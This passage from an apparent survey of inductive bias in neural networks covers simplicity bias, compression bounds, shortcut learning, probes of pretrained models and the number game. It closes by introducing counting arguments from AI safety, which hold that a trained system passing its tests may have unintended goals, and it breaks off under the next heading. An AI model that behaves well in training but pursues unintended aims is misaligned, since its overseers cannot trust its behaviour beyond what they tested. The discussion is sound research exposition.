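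Skalse also objected that the theory doesn't explain why the solutions with a small λ are the ones that generalise on real tasks. For example, we could alter a network by reversing its yes-or-no answers on a fixed, randomly chosen half of all possible inputs. The weights that computed "always no" would then compute a random-looking table, which the altered network would learn exactly as easily as the original learned "always no". Watanabe's formulas apply equally to both networks, but the altered one would do terribly on ordinary tasks. The formulas give the consequences of a parameter-function map, but they don't explain why a real network's map suits real data.

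Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that he did not regard it as a finished theory of deep learning. He agreed that its reliance on unlimited data was a serious question, and that there was a gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. But he thought experiments should decide whether the formulas hold for realistic amounts of data, and said the formulas had worked surprisingly well in small models.

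Bushnaq's later work on the theory removes the need for unlimited data. The regret bound for Solomonoff's mixture also holds when the predictors are weight settings instead of programs. If a fraction V of the prior lies on settings that all predict nearly as well as the best one, the Bayesian learner's total loss exceeds theirs by at most log₂(1/V) bits, for any number of examples. This answers the objection about limits, at least for Bayesian learners. The altered network has the same kind of guarantee, but its V would be tiny for ordinary tasks, so Skalse's point about the target function still holds.

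## Whether a bias toward simple functions is the right one

Skalse's altered network has as strong a bias as the original, but toward functions that are useless for ordinary tasks. A bias toward functions that a network computes easily therefore helps only if real target functions are also easy for it to compute, which we can't determine from the network alone.

### How far real data are from random

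Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that real data and neural networks share a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute this quantity, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Using bzip2, an ordinary compression program, they compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, but only to 836.7 megabytes after shuffling the data. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. Shuffling changes only the order of the data, so the difference comes from patterns in that order.

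A learner also needs patterns that link inputs to labels. A trained classifier can show how strong these are, because it can compress the labels. If it gives the right label y for input x a probability of p(y | x), a suitable code stores that label in about −log₂ p(y | x) bits. Apart from some small terms,

K(labels, given the inputs) ≤ K(classifier) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

For example, a plain list of labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a network's loss averages half a bit per label and the network itself can be described in 40,000 bits, the total is only 65,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings of this kind on image collections and on most of the tabular datasets they tried. Random labels can almost never be shortened this way, so no classifier with a short description can do noticeably better than guessing on a large set of them. This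 result is Goldblum and colleagues' version of a no-free-lunch theorem.

They also trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on data from tables. Each row, such as a record used to predict whether a flight will be late, became a small picture with one feature per pixel. The networks predicted the labels well, even though their design makes little sense when neighbouring pixels stand for unrelated things. A guarantee computed from the length of the compressed network, with the weighted bound that Wilson uses, came close to the actual test error.

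One experiment tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated from short arithmetic expressions. For example, the expression (2 + i) × i, where i is the position in the sequence counting from 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest expression for it. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones.

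GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2 with random weights, which generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols. Here the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so a sequence of identical symbols has complexity 1.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 with random weights, smallest version | 98.00 |
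| GPT-2 with random weights, largest version | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 after training, smallest version | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 after training, largest version | 46.34 |

With so many sequences, the difference of 0.36 between the coin and the random networks cannot be due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. But the average may understate the bias. It would fall by 0.36 if one sequence in 270 were a single repeated symbol, which a coin would almost never produce. On sequences of ten symbols, where the probability of every sequence could be estimated, random networks gave exponentially more probability to the simple ones.

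Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple functions could handle most problems, whatever the amount of data. To illustrate this, they combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet alone reached 93.8% accuracy, ViT-B/16 alone reached 72.0%, and the combination reached 93.9%. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet reached 69.8%, ViT-B/16 reached 81.1%, and the combination matched ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, the combination reached 72.0%, below the 75.2% that GoogLeNet reached alone.

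These experiments are good evidence that real tasks are nothing like a random draw from all functions. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can extend the finding to every dataset. The finding also doesn't show that a given network has the right bias, because a target function can be far from random and still not be the kind of simple function that the network is biased toward.

### What the theorems connect

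Belkin, Wilson and Mingard explain the success of large networks in roughly the same way. Many functions fit the training data, training picks a simple one, and simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. The classical theorems link the capacity of a hypothesis class to the generalisation gap, and they hold whatever the world is like. One can therefore keep the class small without believing that simple functions are more likely to be true.

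The newer accounts refer to a property of a single function, such as a small norm, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links any such property to generalisation. In their view, the word "simplicity" is used in place of one. Belkin has called choosing the smoothest function that fits the data "a very pure form of Occam's razor", which makes the choice sound like applying an established principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues see it as a substantive assumption about which functions are good. Since norms and description lengths depend on the language or the parameters, the assumption must also include a choice of language.

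Two kinds of bound are candidates for the missing theorem. The first kind uses the size of a trained network's weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these bounds use the size to define a class of networks and then apply the classical reasoning to the whole class. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, such bounds typically guarantee nothing. Compression bounds are a better candidate because they apply to the particular function the learner returns and give informative guarantees. But they are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues, who computed some of these bounds, justify this condition by the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, and that assumption about the data is the one that needs defending.

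With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the weighted bound limits the gap between training error and true error to about seven percentage points for any function with a ten-bit code. The limit is the same whether the codes were assigned at random or based on school algebra, provided they were fixed before the data arrived. The bound works by counting functions, since at most 1,024 can have ten-bit codes, and it doesn't establish which functions should get the short codes.

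A small class may also contain no good function, as Sterkenburg and colleagues accept, but a high training error is then a sign of this. A network that can interpolate has no training errors whether or not its bias suits the task.

The objection is convincing against anyone who thinks the word "simple" explains why networks generalise. It has less force against Goldblum and colleagues, who measured whether functions that networks can represent briefly also match real labels, and found evidence of this on the tasks they tried. This leaves open why the match should hold, and how widely.

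### A simple world or simple data

The boldest answer is that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a version by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, who proposes the basic principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify the principle, but argues that reasoning about the world has to start somewhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. They grant that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but this evidence does not help here, because the assumption was supposed to explain that success.

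The bzip2 measurements are evidence independent of that success, because they involve no neural network. But they show only that reviews and speech contain patterns that bzip2 can find. Repeated words let bzip2 shorten a file of reviews whether or not a smooth function can map reviews to star ratings.

Another answer is that people make the data simple. Scientists and engineers decide what to record, how to sort it and which labels to use. These decisions may leave patterns that a machine can find easily, without anyone putting them in by hand. An image network, for instance, receives only the colour values of pixels. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explains some cases better than others. It applies poorly to internet text, which people wrote for their own purposes and developers collect with little further processing.

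In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues report an experiment that bears on this answer, although they ran it to find out whether the bias of ReLU networks is the best one for various tasks. Earlier work had found that the activation function largely controls this bias, so they had a computer search for better activation functions.

The method describes an activation function by its height at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, so the function can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the function to reduce the network's error on held-out data. Each round uses new random weights and a new split of the data, so the search cannot settle on a function that works for only one network.

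On four standard image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions gave almost no improvement over ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a smoothed version that closely resembles the widely used GeLU. When it started from zero, it found wavelike functions that did about as well. The bias of ReLU networks toward simple functions is apparently close to the best available for classifying these images, at least in the small fully connected networks tested.

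They then used the same images but had the network output a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten classes, and they rounded its output to the nearest digit. The learned functions were clearly better than ReLUs on this task. It probably requires the network's output to change more sharply, because digits that look alike, such as 3 and 8, can have values that are far apart. Teney and colleagues measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. More complex networks were more accurate on the number task, but not on classification.

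So whether the same pictures with the same right answers suit the usual bias can depend on how people write the answers down. Engineers often make data simple for networks by dividing a range of numerical answers into intervals, which turns the problem into classification. This is evidence that the second answer is part of the explanation. But the format helps only if the pictures of each digit already resemble one another, and the format doesn't create that resemblance.

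### Tasks that need rougher functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider a more modest defence, in which the bias is right for some kinds of data and wrong for others. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have very particular statistics, with correlations among many pixels at once and a power law describing how the statistics change with scale. On this view, deep networks succeed on images because they are good at finding this kind of structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such accounts a retreat, since they replace one principle for all of induction with a separate investigation of each field, and the useful bias in a given field may not be toward anything we would call simple.

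Most of the experimental evidence favours this modest view. Teney and colleagues tried 16 classification problems with tabular data, on which ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which add up the answers of many trees. In a table, a small change in one column, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the right answer abruptly. With learned activation functions, the networks caught up with the trees. They did best, and sometimes overtook the trees, when each column had its own learned function. Their outputs then changed sharply at particular values of single columns, as those of trees do. The best level of complexity varied, and ReLU networks did quite well on some tables.

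This is consistent with the finding that image networks can learn from tables. Goldblum and colleagues showed that the usual bias is much better than none on tabular data, and Teney and colleagues showed that another bias is better still.

The difference was greatest on algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27. As the sum increases, the correct output rises steadily and then drops to zero, over and over. ReLU networks often show grokking on such tasks, which means they generalise only after a long delay. With a learned activation function, which looked like a sine wave, the network reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner and the delay essentially disappeared. A single function learned across 22 algorithmic tasks scored 61.5% on average, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. The score measures accuracy or speed relative to the best result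 on each task. However, some networks with learned functions lost accuracy when training continued for a long time, whereas ReLU networks that had generalised did not.

A search can be expected to improve on a ReLU because it optimises the activation function for the task. It is more informative that the same search brought almost no improvement on images. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs were chosen through trial and error largely on image problems, which would explain why they suit images so well. They don't dispute that the bias toward simple functions works well on average.

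Even within image classification, the best strength of the bias varies. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied versions of CLIP, a much larger model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They strengthened the bias by smoothing the activation functions, and confirmed the change by comparing the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. In one version, further trained on CIFAR-10, more smoothing raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 96.0% to 96.7%. It also helped on two newer test sets that differ slightly from the original. But it lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6% on images whose pixels an attacker had changed slightly to cause errors.

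The best setting for iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras, used less smoothing than the best setting for CIFAR-10. Another version of CLIP, which started with a stronger bias, did best on iWildCam when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias a little. They suggest that the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures contain mostly coarse information, while wildlife photographs contain fine patterns that a model needs to detect.

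There is also evidence that ordinary networks are often not biased toward simplicity strongly enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, take two training inputs, move in a straight line from one to the other, and fit a polynomial to the network's outputs on the way. They define its *effective degree* as

Σ |cₖ| × k

where cₖ is the coefficient of the polynomial's k-th term. (The terms are Chebyshev polynomials, which make the fit more stable than plain powers.) A coefficient of 2 on the first-degree term and 0.5 on the fourth-degree term gives 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. They average this over many pairs of inputs. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, a lower effective degree went with a smaller generalisation gap, and it was a better guide than the size of the weights or the flatness of the loss.

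They also penalised effective degree during training, which helps test whether the correlation has some other cause. This raised the accuracy of a small image network on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. On ImageNet the gain was 1.4 points with an older training recipe and 0.6 with a stronger one. Agents trained to play four video games also did better on levels they had not seen, or learned to do so faster. On three language tasks the gains were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

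Zhang and colleagues also tracked effective degree during grokking, in a network learning division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, a divided by b is the number that, when multiplied by b, gives a product with remainder a after division by 97. The effective degree rose while the network memorised the examples, then fell as it began to generalise. This is compatible with the results on learned activation functions, because the function that generalises may be simpler than the memorised one and still have more ups and downs than a ReLU network easily produces.

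### Shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues report that their penalty can fail when the simplest feature does not predict reliably. In such cases, the intended function may be fairly simple, but an even simpler one also fits the training data.

Suppose someone trains a network to tell water birds from land birds, using photographs in which every water bird has water behind it and every land bird has land. The network could fit all the data by classifying either the bird itself or the background. Recognising water takes only a rough check of colour and texture, whereas recognising kinds of bird takes many details in many poses. A network biased toward the simpler rule will therefore classify a duck on a lawn as a land bird, even though it made no mistakes in training.

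Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because only a photograph on which the two rules give different answers can change the odds between them. Test data from the same collection would not reveal the problem either, because the background rule generalises to new photographs with the same coincidence.

Teney and colleagues tested an artificial case of the same kind. They trained a ReLU network on images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10, and either half was enough to predict the label. They then tested the network on images in which only one half matched the label. The network relied entirely on the digits, and when only the photographs matched the label, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

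They next learned one activation function to favour the digits and another to favour the photographs. Each moved the network toward the intended half, so gradient descent does not inevitably produce the shortcut. But with the second function, the network was still less accurate on photographs than one trained on photographs alone, and if training continued long enough, it went back to relying mostly on the simpler features. The search also needed held-out images in which only the intended half was informative, so someone had to know in advance which cue was the right one.

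### How much data it takes to change the winning cue

In real image collections, a coincidence usually has exceptions. A few ducks are photographed on lawns, and a rule based on the background misclassifies them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much data a network needs before such exceptions outweigh its preference for the simpler rule.

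They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first describe a rule and then correct its errors. If the rule takes L bits to describe and the labels cost ℓ bits each once the rule is known, the total is

L + N × ℓ

The first term is paid once and the second grows with the data. A simple cue has a low L, and an accurate one has a low ℓ. Suppose rule B is more complicated than rule A but more accurate. Then B gives the shorter total when

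N > (L_B − L_A) / (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

In one of their experiments, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit, shown in one of two colours, was at least 5. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time, so a rule based on colour needs about 0.81 extra bits per label to correct its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe. It then gives the shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. If the colour were right 95% of the time, the colour rule would need only 0.29 extra bits per label, and the shape rule would take about 3,490 examples to become the shorter option. If the colour were always right, the colour rule would remain shorter with any amount of data. To remove a shortcut, it can therefore be better to add examples in which the colour gives the wrong answer than to add more of the same.

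More data can also make a network less reliable. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues gave 15% of the images the wrong label, so the shape rule was right only 85% of the time. The colour carried no information by itself, because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. But each image also had a pattern in its last column of pixels. The pattern came from one set of 50 if the colour's meaning was reversed and from a different set of 50 if it wasn't. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with the colour to predict every label, including the wrong ones.

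Encoding each label here takes about 0.61 bits under the shape rule and none under the pattern rule. If the pattern rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 8,200 examples. A network that switches to the pattern rule predicts the training labels better but will fail on images with new patterns. Until then, the preference for simplicity keeps the network on the shape rule, so a limited amount of data can act as a form of regularisation. Marty and colleagues infer that there may be a range of dataset sizes where a network relies on the intended feature, because there is enough data to rule out the simple shortcut but too little to justify the complex one.

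The two experiments trained small fully connected networks on datasets of different sizes. Across many versions of these experiments, the predicted and observed points of change had a correlation of 0.976. The change came earlier when colour was less reliable and later when the bank of patterns was larger, as the formula implies. The networks changed more gradually than the formula suggests, and they used both cues near the predicted point.

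To measure L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples while a network was still learning the cue. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The measure doesn't require choosing a programming language, because simplicity is defined relative to the network. This also means the account can predict which cue a network will use without giving any reason to think that simple cues are the right ones.

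The method needs a separate dataset for each cue, which is easy to make for coloured digits but hard to get for ordinary photographs. Real photographs also contain many partly informative cues that interact, and Marty and colleagues have not yet extended the theory to those. They expect that a network that has already learned to recognise feathers and beaks during pretraining will need fewer additional bits to describe a rule about birds, so it could learn to rely on the intended feature from much less data.

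## Measuring the biases of pretrained models

Before seeing any new examples, a network that can already recognise feathers and beaks would favour rules that use these features, so pretraining partly acts as a prior. Researchers can study this prior by testing how a model generalises from a few examples that fit many rules, though nobody can determine it by inspecting the weights.

### How pretraining turns into a prior

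A pretrained network can learn something new in two ways. In *fine-tuning*, gradient descent continues from the pretrained weights on a new, usually much smaller dataset. In *in-context learning*, the weights stay fixed and the examples are part of the prompt, the text that the model continues.

In a linear model, fine-tuning matches Bayesian learning exactly. Suppose pretraining leaves the earlier two-weight learner at (2, −1). Gradient descent then ends at (3, 1), the closest point to the start that fits the training example. A Bayesian whose prior is a bell curve centred on (2, −1), equally wide in all directions, ends up with a bell curve centred on (3, 1).

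For a deep network, the Bayesian description is only an analogy. Fine-tuning returns one function, whereas Bayes' rule gives a probability for every function. The order of the examples can change which function SGD finds, but it doesn't affect the Bayesian posterior. The fine-tuned function also depends on the step size and on when training stops, which have nothing to do with what the network learned in pretraining.

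With in-context learning, the training objective connects the pretraining data to the network's inductive bias. Suppose a network trains on lists of input-output pairs from the nineteen-number example. The function f₁(x) = x generated nine lists in ten, and the cubic f₂ generated the rest. A new list begins with the pairs for 4, 8 and 11, which fit both functions. The best prediction for input 0 gives the output 0 a probability of 0.9 and the output 9 a probability of 0.1. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore follow Bayes' rule, and its prior would be the frequency of each function in pretraining. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives theoretical arguments that link this kind of learning to a preference for simple models.

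Real language models don't reach the lowest possible loss, and nobody can list the rules behind internet text or count how often each occurs. The argument also doesn't apply to prompts unlike anything in the pretraining data, because the training loss doesn't measure how the model responds to them.

### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a model's bias matches a given *world model*, which they define as a rule that assigns each input to a state. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. With yes-or-no labels, the probe works as follows:

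1. Give each state a random label, so that move lists leading to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 100 examples labelled this way.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 different datasets.

The labels are random, so no prediction for an unseen state is right or wrong. But a model with the right bias should give the same answer for inputs in the same state and often give different answers for inputs in different states. Each property has a score, with 0 for an uninformative model and 1 for a perfect one. A model that always answers yes scores perfectly on the first property but fails on the second.

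A transformer pretrained on Othello games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures. The pretrained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, which makes sense because pretraining only required them to predict the next move.

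However, pretraining helped the transformer on a related task. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy with pretraining and 75.4% without. They report that models with better probe scores do better on such tasks, but they give the correlations without signs. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten models, the correlations between probe score and accuracy are negative on all three tasks, between −0.48 and −0.96. On this evidence, a poor probe score doesn't mean a model will be bad at learning functions of the state.

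### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' orbits as well as Johannes Kepler did would have a bias toward Isaac Newton's mechanics. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other phenomena.

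They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions of a sun and up to ten planets. The network predicted new orbits very accurately, with a mean squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the last position.

They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

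Vafa and colleagues also tested the network's predictions of force. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five random samples of systems, which they called galaxies.

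| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance, and none includes both masses. The task was feasible. A simple learner that received the true states and based each prediction on the two most similar training examples recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

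The formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence about what the network does instead. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and a search for short formulas will return something strange if no short formula fits.

Another possible objection is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so positions alone barely reveal the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including the true force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Symbolic regression then gave m₁/eʳ, which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

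### What the orbit experiment says about newer models

The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a bias toward the laws behind the data. But the network was small and trained only on coordinates, while large language models also learn from physics textbooks.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three such models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in a prompt. Each model received five orbits of 450 positions, with the force given at ten positions per orbit, and had to predict the force at the rest. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor, even though an inverse-square law and one known force are enough to calculate all the others in an orbit, because the masses are constant within it. But all three models date from the first half of 2025 and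 five orbits are a small sample, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the original failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a token with a random initial representation. Neighbouring positions therefore started out as unrelated as distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers as inputs and added noise to them during training so that small errors would not build up.

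That made the predictions more accurate, but the network still did not settle on Newton's approach. When it could see 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. When it could see only two, the reverse was true. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

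so a network that sees two positions has to work out the acceleration, and hence the force. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it. The longer view also gave better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone favours Kepler's approach.

These experiments were simpler than the original, with the same central mass in every system. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force in the network's internal activity instead of repeating the fine-tuning probe. A network can encode a quantity without relying on it when it learns a new task, which is why Vafa and colleagues tested extrapolation.

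### The number game

Orbits have a correct law, but other data often fit several reasonable rules, and a model may not prefer the same ones as people. Joshua Tenenbaum's *number game* tests whether it does. The player sees a few whole numbers from 1 to 100 that a computer program has produced, such as 2, 16 and 4, and judges whether the program would also produce another number, such as 12.

The examples fit both "even numbers" and "powers of 2", but they do not fit them equally well in the Bayesian sense. If the program picks numbers at random from a set of size |h|, then n examples have the probability 1/|h|ⁿ. There are 50 even numbers in the range and seven powers of 2, which gives

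- (1/50)³ = 1/125,000 for the even numbers
- (1/7)³ = 1/343 for the powers of 2

The examples are therefore about 364 times as probable if the rule is "powers of 2" as if it is "even numbers". Three powers of 2 in a row would be a *suspicious coincidence* if the program were choosing from all even numbers. A learner that considered only these two rules, and started with them equally likely, would give 12 a probability of about 0.3% of fitting the rule, compared with 12% after the single example 2. This preference for smaller sets is called the *size principle*.

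Learners who use the size principle still need a prior. The examples are nearly 13 times as probable under the set that contains only 2, 4 and 16 as under the powers of 2. But people don't consider that set a natural rule, and Tenenbaum's list of rules doesn't include it.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 606 people who had played the game. The study used 146 sets of one to four example numbers, each compatible with at least two of 33 rules, and measured how often the answers matched the compatible rule that covers the fewest numbers. People moved strongly toward that rule as the number of examples grew.

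With a plain question, the models mostly did no better than random guessing. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. Missing knowledge does not explain its poor results, since it was almost always right when asked directly whether a number had a given property.

Padmanabhan and colleagues then listed the relevant properties of each number in the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. GPT-4o's answers now closely matched people's. Worked examples of reasoning about such properties had a similar effect on GPT-4o, but the results for the other models were mixed. The list supplies much of the inductive bias, because it indicates which rules to consider.

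Newer models can still differ from people. *CogGym* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only two of eleven people thought 41 was likely to come next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. The example was one of several selected because models and people disagreed, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

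The models' answer is not a mistake. People seem to have weighed "odd numbers" against "numbers in the teens and thirties". *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a Bayesian model that includes both kinds of hypothesis, with every possible interval between 1 and 100. The interval from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers, so the size principle favours it over the odd numbers by eight to one. But there are 5,050 possible intervals, and if they share a fixed amount of prior probability, each gets very little. How likely 41 is therefore depends on how much prior probability the intervals have in total.

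Pretraining can also give a network a chosen prior. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) first trains a network to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the number game, then fine-tunes it on people's answers to find out what the Bayesian model misses.

### Logically simple rules in prompts

The models in the *CogGym* example chose the rule that is quickest to state, which is not always the one that covers the fewest numbers. Other studies test this preference using logical formulas. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that language models' success at learning a concept from a prompt closely tracked its Boolean complexity, roughly the length of the shortest logical formula for it. But this could be because long formulas are harder to apply, even for a model with no preference among the rules that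 fit the examples.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 prefers simple rules. Given a string of 0s and 1s, a simple rule returned the first bit, and a more complicated one returned the more common value among three chosen bits. When every example in the prompt fitted both rules, GPT-4 applied the simple one to new inputs. When the examples fitted only the complicated rule, it used that one. This is consistent with a preference bias, though the test was narrow because it compared only two rules.

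### Putting a number on the bias a task requires

These tests identify which rules a model prefers. Another line of work asks how much inductive bias a task needs, whatever the model. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define the amount as

I = −log₂ P(error on new data ≤ ε | the function fits the training data)

where P is the probability for a function drawn at random from a very broad hypothesis space, and ε is the error one is willing to accept.

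In the tennis problem, 2²¹ functions fit the three examples and only one is right about all 21 unseen days, so a perfect answer requires 21 bits. Accepting up to two mistakes lowers this to about 13 bits, because 232 of the functions make two mistakes or fewer. If the space contains only the 109 simple rules and the target is among them, six rules fit and a perfect answer requires 2.6 bits.

For images, Boopathy and colleagues could not count functions, so they used an approximation:

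I ≈ (2d²E − nd) × B

d is the number of classes and n is the number of training examples. The functions are sums of waves, and E is the number of waves available. Specifying a function takes 2d²E numbers, and each example fixes d of them. Each remaining number takes B bits to specify, and B rises slowly as the accepted error falls. E grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the images really vary, so that number largely determines the result.

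Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the approximation with sampling. They choose a distribution over functions fitted to the training data, sample from it, and measure each sampled function's error on test data. Almost no sampled functions reach the target error, so they fit a curve to the errors and use its tail to estimate how rare such functions are. They used two distributions, one from a kernel method, which makes very broad assumptions about smoothness, and one from training a nine-layer network many times from random weights.

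| Dataset | Estimated dimension | Bits, 2023 measure | Bits, 2024, kernel | Bits, 2024, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 14 | 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 19 | 10³¹ | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 27 | 3 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 48 | 10⁴¹ | – | – |

The order matches most people's sense of which tasks are hard, but the 2023 figures themselves mean little. A network with 100 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes only 3.2 billion bits to write down. The measure gives far more because it starts from a nearly uniform prior over a very large space, whereas a description of a network uses a language in which such functions have short descriptions. The published figures for ImageNet also vary by a factor of about 100 between parts of the paper.

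A more serious limit is that the 2023 measure ignores how simple the target function is. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that the real ImageNet requires exactly as many bits as a version in which every output is zero, or one with a random target function from the same hypothesis space. The measure therefore reflects the size of the space a learner has to search, but not the patterns that make real images learnable.

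In the 2024 estimates, the 37.6 bits for MNIST mean that about one in 200 billion trained networks would reach the target error. Using neural networks instead of the kernel method reduces the required bias by about 2,500 bits, which is most of the bias that the kernel lacks. On Omniglot, where a learner must recognise handwritten characters after seeing one example of each, the reduction is only about 930 bits, from 2,857 to 1,926.

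But nobody can train 200 billion networks to check these numbers, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond the data. Some of the results are also odd. The method assigns AlexNet, a convolutional network, 0 bits on CIFAR-10, so a typical fully connected network should do at least as well. Yet in experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, a small AlexNet was far more accurate on these photographs than fully connected networks. This may be because the 2024 study used squared error for its own networks but error rates from earlier papers for other models.

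The same method could measure what pretraining contributes. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of a pretrained network on a task, train the same number of networks from random weights, and compare how many bits each group still needs. The 2024 study sampled only networks that started from random weights.

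## What inductive bias implies for the behaviour of trained AI systems

A trained AI system will meet situations that its training data did not cover, and what it does in them depends on its inductive bias. A well-known argument for expecting trouble starts from the fact that many functions fit the same data. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that many possible systems would behave well in training and most of them are not what the designers meant, so the designers will probably get an unintended one.

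### Many ways to pass the same test

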